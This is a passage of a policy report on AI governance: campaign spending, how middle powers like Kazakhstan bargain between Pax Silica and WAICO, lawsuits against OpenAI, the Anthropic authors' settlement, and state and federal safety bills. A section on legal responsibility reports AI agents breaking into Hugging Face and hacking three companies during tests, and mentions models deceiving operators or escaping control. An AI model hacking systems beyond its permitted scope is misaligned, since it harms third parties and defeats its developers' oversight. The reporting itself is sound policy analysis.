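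Koltai examined more than 300 of the networks' online video campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA. Public First's committees also changed their message to suit each party's voters. Victories won this way do not show that voters supported the funders' AI policies.

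Spending figures show who can afford to take part and which elections they care about, but not whether a politician changed a vote. They can also miss influence that comes from the threat of spending. Leading the Future had $39 million in the bank at the end of 2025, and no filing would show whether a candidate avoided criticising AI companies for fear of becoming its next target.

Blocking a law can also take less money than passing one. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto those that pass. Opponents of federal AI rules therefore need only 41 senators to stop a bill, however many voters want it.

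## How countries outside the United States and China bargain

Foreign governments will have no vote in how Congress settles the argument over AI rules, and few can build a model that competes with the best American and Chinese ones. They can still improve their position by controlling something the two powers need, building an alternative, making good use of what they can buy, dealing with both powers, or joining forces with one another. Most combine several of these strategies.

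| Strategy | Main cost | Leverage | Who can use it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a chokepoint | Decades of investment in one industry | Others cannot do without the product | A few places, such as Taiwan | Buyers find another supplier, or the holder depends too much on them to threaten them |
| Build a national model | Chips, researchers and electricity | A fallback if a foreign supplier makes demands | Rich countries; poorer ones can adapt an open model | The model falls too far behind, or its chips need a foreign licence |
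| Adopt quickly | Training, new software and growing dependence | A little, as a valued customer | Any country with reliable electricity and internet | A supplier raises prices or withdraws after switching has become hard |
| Deal with both powers | Suspicion on both sides | Each power has to compete with the other's offer | Countries that have something both powers want | One power insists on exclusivity |
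| Pool resources | Money and some national control | A bigger market and shared facilities | Countries with complementary industries | Members fight over who pays and who benefits |

### Chips, a national model and fast adoption

Taiwan makes about 60% of the world's chips and over 90% of the most advanced ones, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026). If it stopped exporting them, AI developers everywhere would soon run short. But Taiwan would also wreck its most important industry and anger the United States, which supplies most of its weapons.

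Despite this chokepoint, Taiwan is only an observer in Pax Silica, the group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and computing power that AI needs. Canada and Estonia are also observers. Taiwan's disputed status as a state probably explains why it is not a full member.

A chokepoint is more useful for discouraging pressure than for applying it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives similar advice to Europe, Japan and South Korea, which supply memory chips, chipmaking machines and materials. Open threats would invite a confrontation and encourage buyers to find other suppliers. US export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so these countries don't fully control their chokepoints.

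South Korea is also building national models by supporting competing groups of Korean companies. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, far fewer than the American or Chinese total. Brookings says these don't match the best foreign models but finds the results striking for a country with far fewer resources. A decent national model limits what a foreign supplier can demand, because the government can manage without the supplier if it has to.

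Countries that develop their own AI models still need chips. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories and plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The US government could therefore delay or stop the project by restricting exports of those chips, even though the project is meant to make Japan less dependent on other countries.

Adapting an open-weight model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* notes that the two main Kazakh-language models build on weights published by Meta. These models may serve Kazakh speakers better than a general model, but they give the government little leverage. Meta's newest models are closed, so later versions of the Kazakh models may need a different base model.

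Singapore has no frontier developer and has concentrated on using AI. Its people use generative AI far more than Americans do, and Business Standard reports that Anthropic is setting up its latest Asian office there. Singapore's leverage as a customer is modest because it has only about six million people. Adoption can even reduce a country's leverage if its ministries and companies build all their work around one supplier.

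Fast adoption is safest when cheap or open models are nearly as good as the best ones, as in two of Carnegie's four scenarios. When they are much worse, a cut-off like the one in June 2026 does the most damage to the countries that have adopted the best models fastest. A government can reduce this risk by buying software that works with several models, though it may have to give up features that only one supplier offers.

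### Kazakhstan joins both groups

Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, and Kassenova's *Kazakhstan* (2026) calls it a "lightweight" by conventional measures of power. But it has things that both the United States and China want. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026). It also has other important metals and cheap electricity for data centres, and it lies on the trade route between China and Europe.

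Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI will become a new export industry, but the country lacks the technology. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence.

On 25 June 2026, Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington. On 16 July he was in Shanghai to sign the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the AI conference there the next day.

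The two groups differ in form as well as leadership. The comparison below draws on ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* and Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
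|---|---|---|
| Leading power | United States | China |
| Size | 7 signatories in December 2025, 25 by August 2026 | 29 signatories in July 2026, later 38 |
| Members | Many rich US allies, the EU and India | Mostly developing countries; no G7 or EU country among the first 29 |
| Form | Declaration that does not bind its signatories | Formal organisation with a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out |
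| Main subject | Supply chains and investment | Common rules and standards, and narrower gaps between countries |

A country can formally belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement covers civilian cooperation and mentions no duty to share data, computing power or controlled technology. Conflict is more likely over particular projects. Pax Silica expects its members to screen investments and protect sensitive technology, so the United States might object if a Chinese company helped to run a data centre full of American chips.

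Kazakhstan has attracted investment from both the United States and China. In June the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. They plan to invest up to $10 billion in a site with 100,000 chips at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town. The minister expects to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (The Astana Times, 2026) gives the eventual goal as one gigawatt. Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials.

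These figures don't show what either membership was worth. The Chinese investment covers the whole economy and came before Kazakhstan joined WAICO. The $10 billion is only planned, and Kazakhstan agreed to it in the same month it joined Pax Silica, so membership may have been as much a result of closer relations with Washington as a cause of the deal.

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 partner governments to choose. The draft, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post, warns them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". All 35 had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it.

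Kazakhstan kept working with China on AI despite American pressure. Four days after the report, its academy of sciences agreed with China's to develop an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). At the end of August, a senior American diplomat, Paul Kapur, reportedly told officials in Kazakhstan that he was concerned about the country's double membership. Tokayev then told China's state news agency that his country's views on fair access to technology were in harmony with China's.

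The State Department has since taken a similar position in public. It said that a country cannot count as a trusted member of Pax Silica if it is also "substantively engaging" in projects that promote a rival vision of advanced AI, Business Standard reports. Washington could still decide that attending WAICO's meetings does not count as substantive engagement. Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups on 22 October.

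Losing its place in Pax Silica might not hurt Kazakhstan much by itself. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but finds that it has produced few tangible results. Kazakhstan would be hurt far more if the United States refused to license the chips for Ekibastuz. The United States also has something to lose, because it wants Kazakh minerals and would not want to push Kazakhstan closer to China.

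A compromise might treat minerals and computing differently. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said in January that different issues raise "different levels of sensitivity", and contrasted minerals with chip factories. Kazakhstan could then keep selling metals to the group while its data centres faced stricter conditions. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a consultant in Washington, thinks Kazakhstan miscalculated by not expecting the United States to set a limit, but he also thinks American pressure could easily backfire.

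Other governments want the same freedom. Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia's chips, and its AI company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model. Indonesia has joined only WAICO but wants to work with both powers. Singapore, one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, says it is considering joining WAICO. If it does, Washington will find it harder to treat Kazakhstan as the only exception.

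### Three proposals for a coalition

Countries that don't want to depend on the United States or China could combine their strengths. Proposals from Brookings, ECFR and Chatham House differ mainly in what those countries would share.

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the most expensive work, such as large training runs and computing facilities, while each country keeps control over how it uses the results. The members would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports rather than try to build a better general chatbot. In those areas, a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments would promise in advance to buy a certain share of these systems from one another's suppliers.

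ECFR proposes an EU-led club that would include countries such as India, Canada and Australia. Its members would fund joint research into cheaper ways to reach the frontier. The EU would let partners use its planned AI "gigafactories" if they paid a reasonable share and opened their own computing facilities in return. The club could later offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese products, which would improve their bargaining position too.

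Under Chatham House's narrower proposal, middle powers would share information about AI-assisted cyberattacks, help one another in a crisis and negotiate with AI companies as a group. They could build on an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host confidential talks if official American and Chinese channels broke down.

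#### Can they afford it?

Chatham House's plan mostly requires staff and trust. Brookings estimates that its own plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Even $300 billion over five years would be $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of what five American technology companies expected to invest in 2026.

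Europe's record so far is modest. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money. The first are not expected to open until about mid-2028.

Public purchasing offers a much larger sum. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. If they committed 1% of that to the coalition's products, suppliers could count on €20 billion a year, and governments would not need to borrow for it. But unless the products are good, hospitals and railways would end up with worse equipment for the sake of the coalition's independence.

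Two European projects show how a coalition's form affects its success. Airbus became a successful aircraft maker because it was a company with its own finances, binding orders from airlines and a duty to deliver planes. Gaia-X, which set out to create a European cloud network, had little capital, and no single party was responsible for a product. After years of work on standards, it had not produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

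#### Do the members want the same thing?

EU countries compete over who will host the computers and whose companies will benefit. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea have unresolved worries about sharing technology. Japan and India also prefer lighter regulation than the EU does, so ECFR suggests that the club it proposes start by building AI and leave common rules for later.

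Most of the proposed members already belong to Pax Silica. ECFR had seen the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi as a chance for the EU to find partners. India joined Pax Silica there, according to Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026). India can still work with Europe, but its decision shows that American technology was an attractive offer.

The draft letter to partners could make a separate coalition harder to form. It warns against "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, and Brookings points out that the phrase could also cover a project by America's own allies. Washington could respond to such a project by attaching conditions to chip sales or cloud contracts. Coalition members would therefore need to stockpile chips and have software that can move between suppliers before they risked that response.

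#### Do companies hold the power?

Newman objects that plans for middle powers wrongly assume states are still the main players. If companies decide who gets the best models, an agreement among governments may achieve little.

But governments can bargain with companies too. According to Chatham House, by early June 2026 Anthropic had offered the EU access to its Mythos model after talks, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. Both companies want European customers and need to deal with European regulators. A small country might not have received the same offers on its own, which supports the case for negotiating as a group.

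A company can keep its promises only if its own government allows it to, as the suspension in June showed. So although Newman's objection is a good reason for a coalition to deal with companies directly, a coalition that dealt only with them would still be exposed to decisions by the US government.

Chatham House's plan is the most likely to start soon because it requires little of anyone. It would help members respond to an attack, but it wouldn't give them a model of their own. Brookings's proposal would provide more independence, but only if governments commit large sums for years, and they have struggled to agree on far smaller projects.

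### Countries with little to trade

Many small and poor states make no memory chips, have no large market and cannot afford a gigafactory, so they may have to accept whatever terms they are offered. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that even middle powers such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia could become sources of data, testing grounds for new products or customers for surveillance systems. Small, poor states have less to bargain with, so they may find these outcomes harder to avoid.

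Some small countries have a location or minerals that larger powers want. The United States chose Panama for a pilot project that will use AI to improve ports and customs, largely because of the Panama Canal. A landlocked country with few minerals has nothing comparable to offer.

American attention has also been uneven. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States courted a few wealthy states, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and mostly overlooked countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. If it overlooked these regional powers, less influential countries such as Malawi or Laos could expect even less attention.

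China has offered more to poorer countries. The research lab AidData counts at least 77 low- and middle-income countries where China has provided official grants or loans for projects that use or support AI. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the main recipients. The recipients benefit from the rivalry because it gives China a political reason to be generous, but they have to repay the loans, and a project may tie a ministry to Chinese suppliers. AidData's count does not measure how well the projects work.

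Some of these countries also have a formal place in WAICO. Its first 29 signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran called for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries and proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). An Iranian official said some members liked the idea of the department. Affordable computing power would be more valuable to a poor member than the department, but providing it would cost China much more.

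### What the India summit and the UN bodies offer

Three other forums are open to countries that belong to neither group. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two of them, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance.

| Forum | Who sits there | What it can decide | What it has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups | Voluntary commitments | A declaration in favour of wider access to AI and its benefits |
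| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts who serve as individuals, with at most two of any nationality | What to say about the evidence in its yearly report, without prescribing policy | No rules for states or companies |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and other groups | Nothing binding; the two chairs summarise the discussion | No binding rules at its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026 |

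The New Delhi meeting was the first in the series of global AI summits to be held in a developing country. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, partly because it is not binding. Bean notes that the declaration describes a large demand for AI training and education in developing countries, which gives their governments something to cite when they ask for help. India's most concrete result was its place in Pax Silica, which it negotiated outside the main programme.

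The scientific panel could be useful to small states despite its lack of power. Few poor countries have an institute that can test a frontier model or check a company's claims about one. A health ministry deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system could use the panel's reports instead of relying on the seller. But the reports are yearly and developers release new models every few months, so a report will often be out of date. It also may not cover the product the ministry wants to buy.

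A small state can raise its own concerns and look for allies at the dialogue. Kazakhstan used the Geneva meeting to call for common approaches to data protection, security and accountability, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026). Governments with similar problems could also use the meetings to agree on shared contract terms, such as a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws a model. They would then have to get the companies to accept those terms.

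UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Every nation already has a seat in the General Assembly, where a majority can outvote a powerful state. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. But the Assembly could not have forced an American company to sell a model or an American official to approve a shipment of chips.

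## Legal and institutional protection for weaker parties

Unlike the UN General Assembly, courts and legislatures can force a company to pay for harm, publish what it knows or stop shutting out smaller firms. Most frontier developers are American, so American law matters most here. But by December 2026, most of the American proposals that would help weaker parties were still drafts.

### Suing OpenAI

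On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Florida had sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman as a defendant.

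Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of using children as "lab rats in a race to be the first", according to *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026). No court has yet established any of the states' claims. OpenAI says it has protections for young users that many other AI products lack.

The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, arguing that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. A company can answer such a claim by making its product safer or by promising less. The states therefore add a claim of public nuisance, which means endangering the public at large and doesn't depend on what the company promised. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders that change how ChatGPT treats young users. A much broader demand would restrict OpenAI's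 work on self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

A state lawsuit costs the victims nothing, but the penalties normally go to the state, and the attorney general decides what to give up in a settlement. Families who want compensation usually have to sue for themselves. Geo News reports dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and violence. Some plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safeguards, which is close to accusing it of releasing the model too early.

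One of these cases concerns an outsider, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut who was killed by her son. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his delusions (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). She could not have protected herself by choosing a different chatbot. But her estate has to show that ChatGPT helped cause the killing, which is hard because her son's own decision came in between.

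Responsibility is clearer when a developer runs the AI itself. OpenAI has admitted that its agent broke into Hugging Face during a test for which the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic disclosed nine days after that admission that its models had hacked three companies because a test environment was still connected to the internet. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks.

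Most victims of cyberattacks are in a weaker position than Hugging Face. They were attacked by a criminal who may have used several models, and they would have to find out which ones and show that a developer should have prevented the attack.

Two proposals in Congress, neither of which is law, would make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The CLAIM Act, a draft from Lori Trahan, would help third parties sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law. A victim could then argue that the design was defective, even if the company had promised nothing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* says the aim is to stop developers treating safety as secondary to releasing products as quickly as possible. Both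 proposals would raise liability, as Choi and colleagues' formula may require.

### What authors received from Anthropic

On 20 July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and the authors and other copyright owners whose books the company had copied from pirate libraries. Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page from the authors' own lawyers, calls it probably the largest copyright recovery ever.

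The settlement covers 482,460 works, and by 16 April authors or publishers had claimed 440,490 of them, according to Silicon Canals. Each work should receive roughly $3,000 before costs and fees. The judge cut the lawyers' share to about $102 million. If the remaining money goes to the works claimed by April, each gets about $3,175, minus other costs. An author who splits this evenly with a publisher would receive about $1,590. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, so some of the money may take a while to arrive.

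To qualify, a book had to have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and be in one of two pirate collections that Anthropic downloaded. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office, broadly within five years of publication and before Anthropic copied it. This left out many authors, especially foreign and self-published ones, who own their copyright but had not registered it in the United States.

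Anthropic downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026). Some were duplicates, so it is unclear how many books were excluded from the settlement. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that the copyright owners of excluded books can still sue. But they have less to gain from suing, because American law generally denies statutory damages to owners who registered their copyrights too late.

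Statutory damages gave the authors much of their bargaining power against Anthropic. A court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies, without proof of what the owner lost. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed over $72 billion for the listed works. A bakery that loses its savings in a cyberattack cannot make a comparable threat.

The settlement discourages piracy more than it discourages training on books. The court had already ruled that Anthropic could train on books it acquired legally, so authors whose books it bought receive nothing. Anthropic also says it did not use the pirated collections to train any model it has sold. At its March 2026 revenue rate, the company would take in the settlement's $1.5 billion in about 18 days.

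A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require AI developers to get permission even for works they acquired legally. This would help authors, but large developers could afford licences more easily than small ones.

### What developers must disclose

Three states have laws that make frontier developers disclose safety information. The table draws on Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the text of California's law as signed in 2025.

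| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Main features | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection; penalties up to $1 million per violation | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million for a first violation | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

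Disclosure makes it harder for a developer to hide dangers or quietly break its own rules. Before these laws, a developer that ignored its published framework mainly risked its reputation. But a developer can still publish a weak framework and follow it. The Illinois audits should reveal more because someone outside the company will check its work.

Only the state can enforce the California and New York laws, so someone harmed by a violation cannot use them to claim compensation. Incident reports also go to state officials rather than to victims. The laws may still help a victim indirectly if evidence from an investigation becomes public.

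A $1 million fine is small for the largest developers: at its March revenue rate, Anthropic would take in that much in about 18 minutes. New York lawmakers have proposed daily fines, with a maximum of $3 million a day for repeat violations (PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*). A month of fines at that maximum would total $90 million, a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue.

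The revenue test also lets some powerful companies avoid the heaviest duties. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* criticizes a federal draft with a similar test for this reason, citing Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded developer with no revenue. New York's proposal would close the gap by also covering any developer that has spent over $1 billion on its models in three years.

California may soon go further than disclosure. Its governor has recommended that the state be able to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the computing power that companies use for AI-run research. Wiblin points out that California can act without a vote in Congress and that its laws can apply to companies that merely do business there. The governor's proposals are not yet law, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

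### Employees who warn outsiders

Whistleblower laws discourage companies from punishing employees who raise concerns. Connecticut's law focuses on internal reporting channels and whistleblower protection, according to Tam. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger, whether to the attorney general, the federal government or someone in the company with the power to deal with it.

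That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so it's unclear whether SB 53 would have protected Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. He might have had a stronger case if he had taken the same worry to the attorney general, but an official may lack the expertise to understand it quickly. Adding approved evaluators to the list would fix this, as long as they had to keep trade secrets confidential.

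The law also protects employees only after they recognise the danger and decide to speak up. Foreign contractors who label data for an intermediary are unlikely to qualify for this protection.

### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI that Congress was considering by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

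| Proposal | How it would work | What it would give an injured third party |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Independent organisations check developers, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws stay in force; easier lawsuits would come from Trahan's separate CLAIM Act |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Mainly prevention, since approval comes before the harm |
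| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet federal standards | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act offers outsiders the most protection, but its liability rule fits the break-in at Hugging Face better than an attack by a criminal who directed a model. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill also includes civil penalties, which may deter developers but don't compensate victims.

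The way a bill is worded can exclude the people it is meant to help. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face. It would fine a company that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day, about a quarter of Anthropic's daily revenue at the March rate. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The agent that attacked Hugging Face used an unreleased model and began inside a test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

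Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon kill or badly injure over 50 people, or cause losses above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An AI system that bankrupted a few hundred small firms might never meet these conditions. The draft would protect whistleblowers but override some state laws.

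For now, federal policy depends mainly on companies' cooperation. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies on internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, so an injured person cannot enforce it. A White House group has since told developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

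### Can more competition make the race safer?

Governments can use competition law to help small firms. They can break up a company that sells essential services to its own competitors, or make it easier for customers to switch suppliers and for new firms to enter the market.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed barring companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Google, for example, could no longer rent chips to Anthropic while selling a rival model. A cloud company without its own models would have less reason to favour one developer over another, so start-ups could expect fairer treatment.

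If the start-up then raised enough money to build a frontier model, the race would have one more competitor. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an additional competitor can make a race more dangerous. A policy that helps small firms can therefore be bad for the people who would suffer from an accident.

Making it easier for customers to switch AI providers could both slow the race to release and help small developers. If customers could take what an AI agent has learned about them to a rival, being first would be worth less. In the release race that Choi and colleagues model, both firms wait if the first-mover advantage is small enough. Easier switching would also help a small developer win customers, though it could lead more firms to enter the market.

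Governments can reduce the danger of speeding up the AI race by opening parts of the market where new entrants won't become frontier developers. A start-up that builds accounting software on another company's model needs fair prices and notice of changes, and providing these doesn't speed up the race much. Public compute can also help researchers who study models but aren't trying to build the most powerful one.

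Jayapal would combine the breakup with federal approval of high-risk systems, so new competitors could not skip testing. But every AI company, including small ones, would need a charter and have to pay fees and meet the conditions. The framework doesn't define an AI company. If the definition were broad, these requirements could keep small companies out of the market, even though the law is meant to weaken the largest ones.

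Competition authorities in Portugal, France, Britain and Japan have studied the market for AI models, but according to Choi and colleagues, none has systematically examined how competition affects safety. The researchers suggest that the authorities may not see safety as their job, or may want to remove barriers to entry because their countries are trying to keep up in AI.

### When rivals may agree to be careful

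Antitrust law lets a developer pause on its own, but an agreement between rivals to pause can be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers who agreed to keep their best models off the market for six months would be limiting what customers could buy, even if both feared an accident.

The US Supreme Court rejected this kind of safety argument in 1978. An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public. It left room for rules that promote competition, so a shared testing method would probably carry less legal risk than a shared release date.

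There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors on common standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had legitimate technical discussions, but also used them to limit a technology that would have made the air cleaner for everyone. AI developers could similarly agree on a standard that is too weak.

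A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and a June draft bill would extend this protection until 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The protection should cover a warning that attackers are exploiting a particular flaw. It less clearly covers a test result showing that a model can help design a biological weapon or that it deceives its operators.

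Developers face less antitrust risk if the government requires all of them to take the same precaution. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, so developers would not need a private agreement. A voluntary accord with the president gives them less protection, because only Congress can create an exemption from antitrust law. If several developers secretly agreed to go further than the accord, another company or a customer could still sue them.

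### Promises to share the profits

Preventing harm doesn't ensure that people outside the AI industry share in its gains. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a *windfall clause*, a promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The company would sign before it knew whether it would win the race, when the promise would cost it little.

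Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year and a company promises to give away 20% of any annual profit above 1% of that output. The threshold would be $1.2 trillion. If the company made a profit of $2 trillion, it would give away 20% of the $800 billion above the threshold, which is $160 billion, or about $20 for each person in the world if divided equally. A company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe nothing, although that is far more than any company makes today.

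A windfall clause can be binding if a company signs it as a contract and someone has the right to enforce it. The company could still try to move its profits to another firm or country. No major developer appears to have signed one.

The clause could also make a race less dangerous. Competitors who expect to receive something when a rival wins have less to fear from losing, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model less hostility lowers the risk. But $20 per person would do little to reassure a government that feared military defeat.

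OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it capped investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, so $1 billion could earn at most $100 billion. According to Florida's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, SoftBank later agreed to invest $40 billion but made half of that conditional on lifting the cap. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025.

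The complaint also says that OpenAI's value rose from about $17 billion around ChatGPT's launch to over $850 billion. A hundredfold cap would not yet have limited someone who invested at the lower value, because that increase is only fiftyfold. The cap would have mattered mainly if OpenAI became far more valuable still, which is also when the public would have had the most to gain. Nobody outside the company was receiving money under the cap when it was removed, so its removal ended no existing payments.

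A company mission is usually easier to change or ignore than a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. That duty is legally binding, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, which excludes people such as data workers and neighbours of data centres. Jayapal's framework would give the public more of a voice by putting a union representative and a public-interest advocate on each company's board, but the other directors could outvote them.

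Public ownership would give people a firmer claim, because the company could not cancel it by changing its mission. If the US government owned 5% of a company worth $850 billion, its stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. The government could pay residents a yearly dividend, as Alaska does from a fund built on oil revenue. But it would also profit when the company grew quickly, which could make it less willing to impose a costly delay.

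### Comparing the protections

| Instrument | Incentive it changes | Who can use it | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | Makes harm more expensive | People who can prove who caused their loss | A $1.5 billion settlement for authors; the cases over deaths are unresolved |
| State lawsuits | Threatens penalties and forced changes to products | Attorneys general | Eight states' cases filed in October, with nothing yet established in court |
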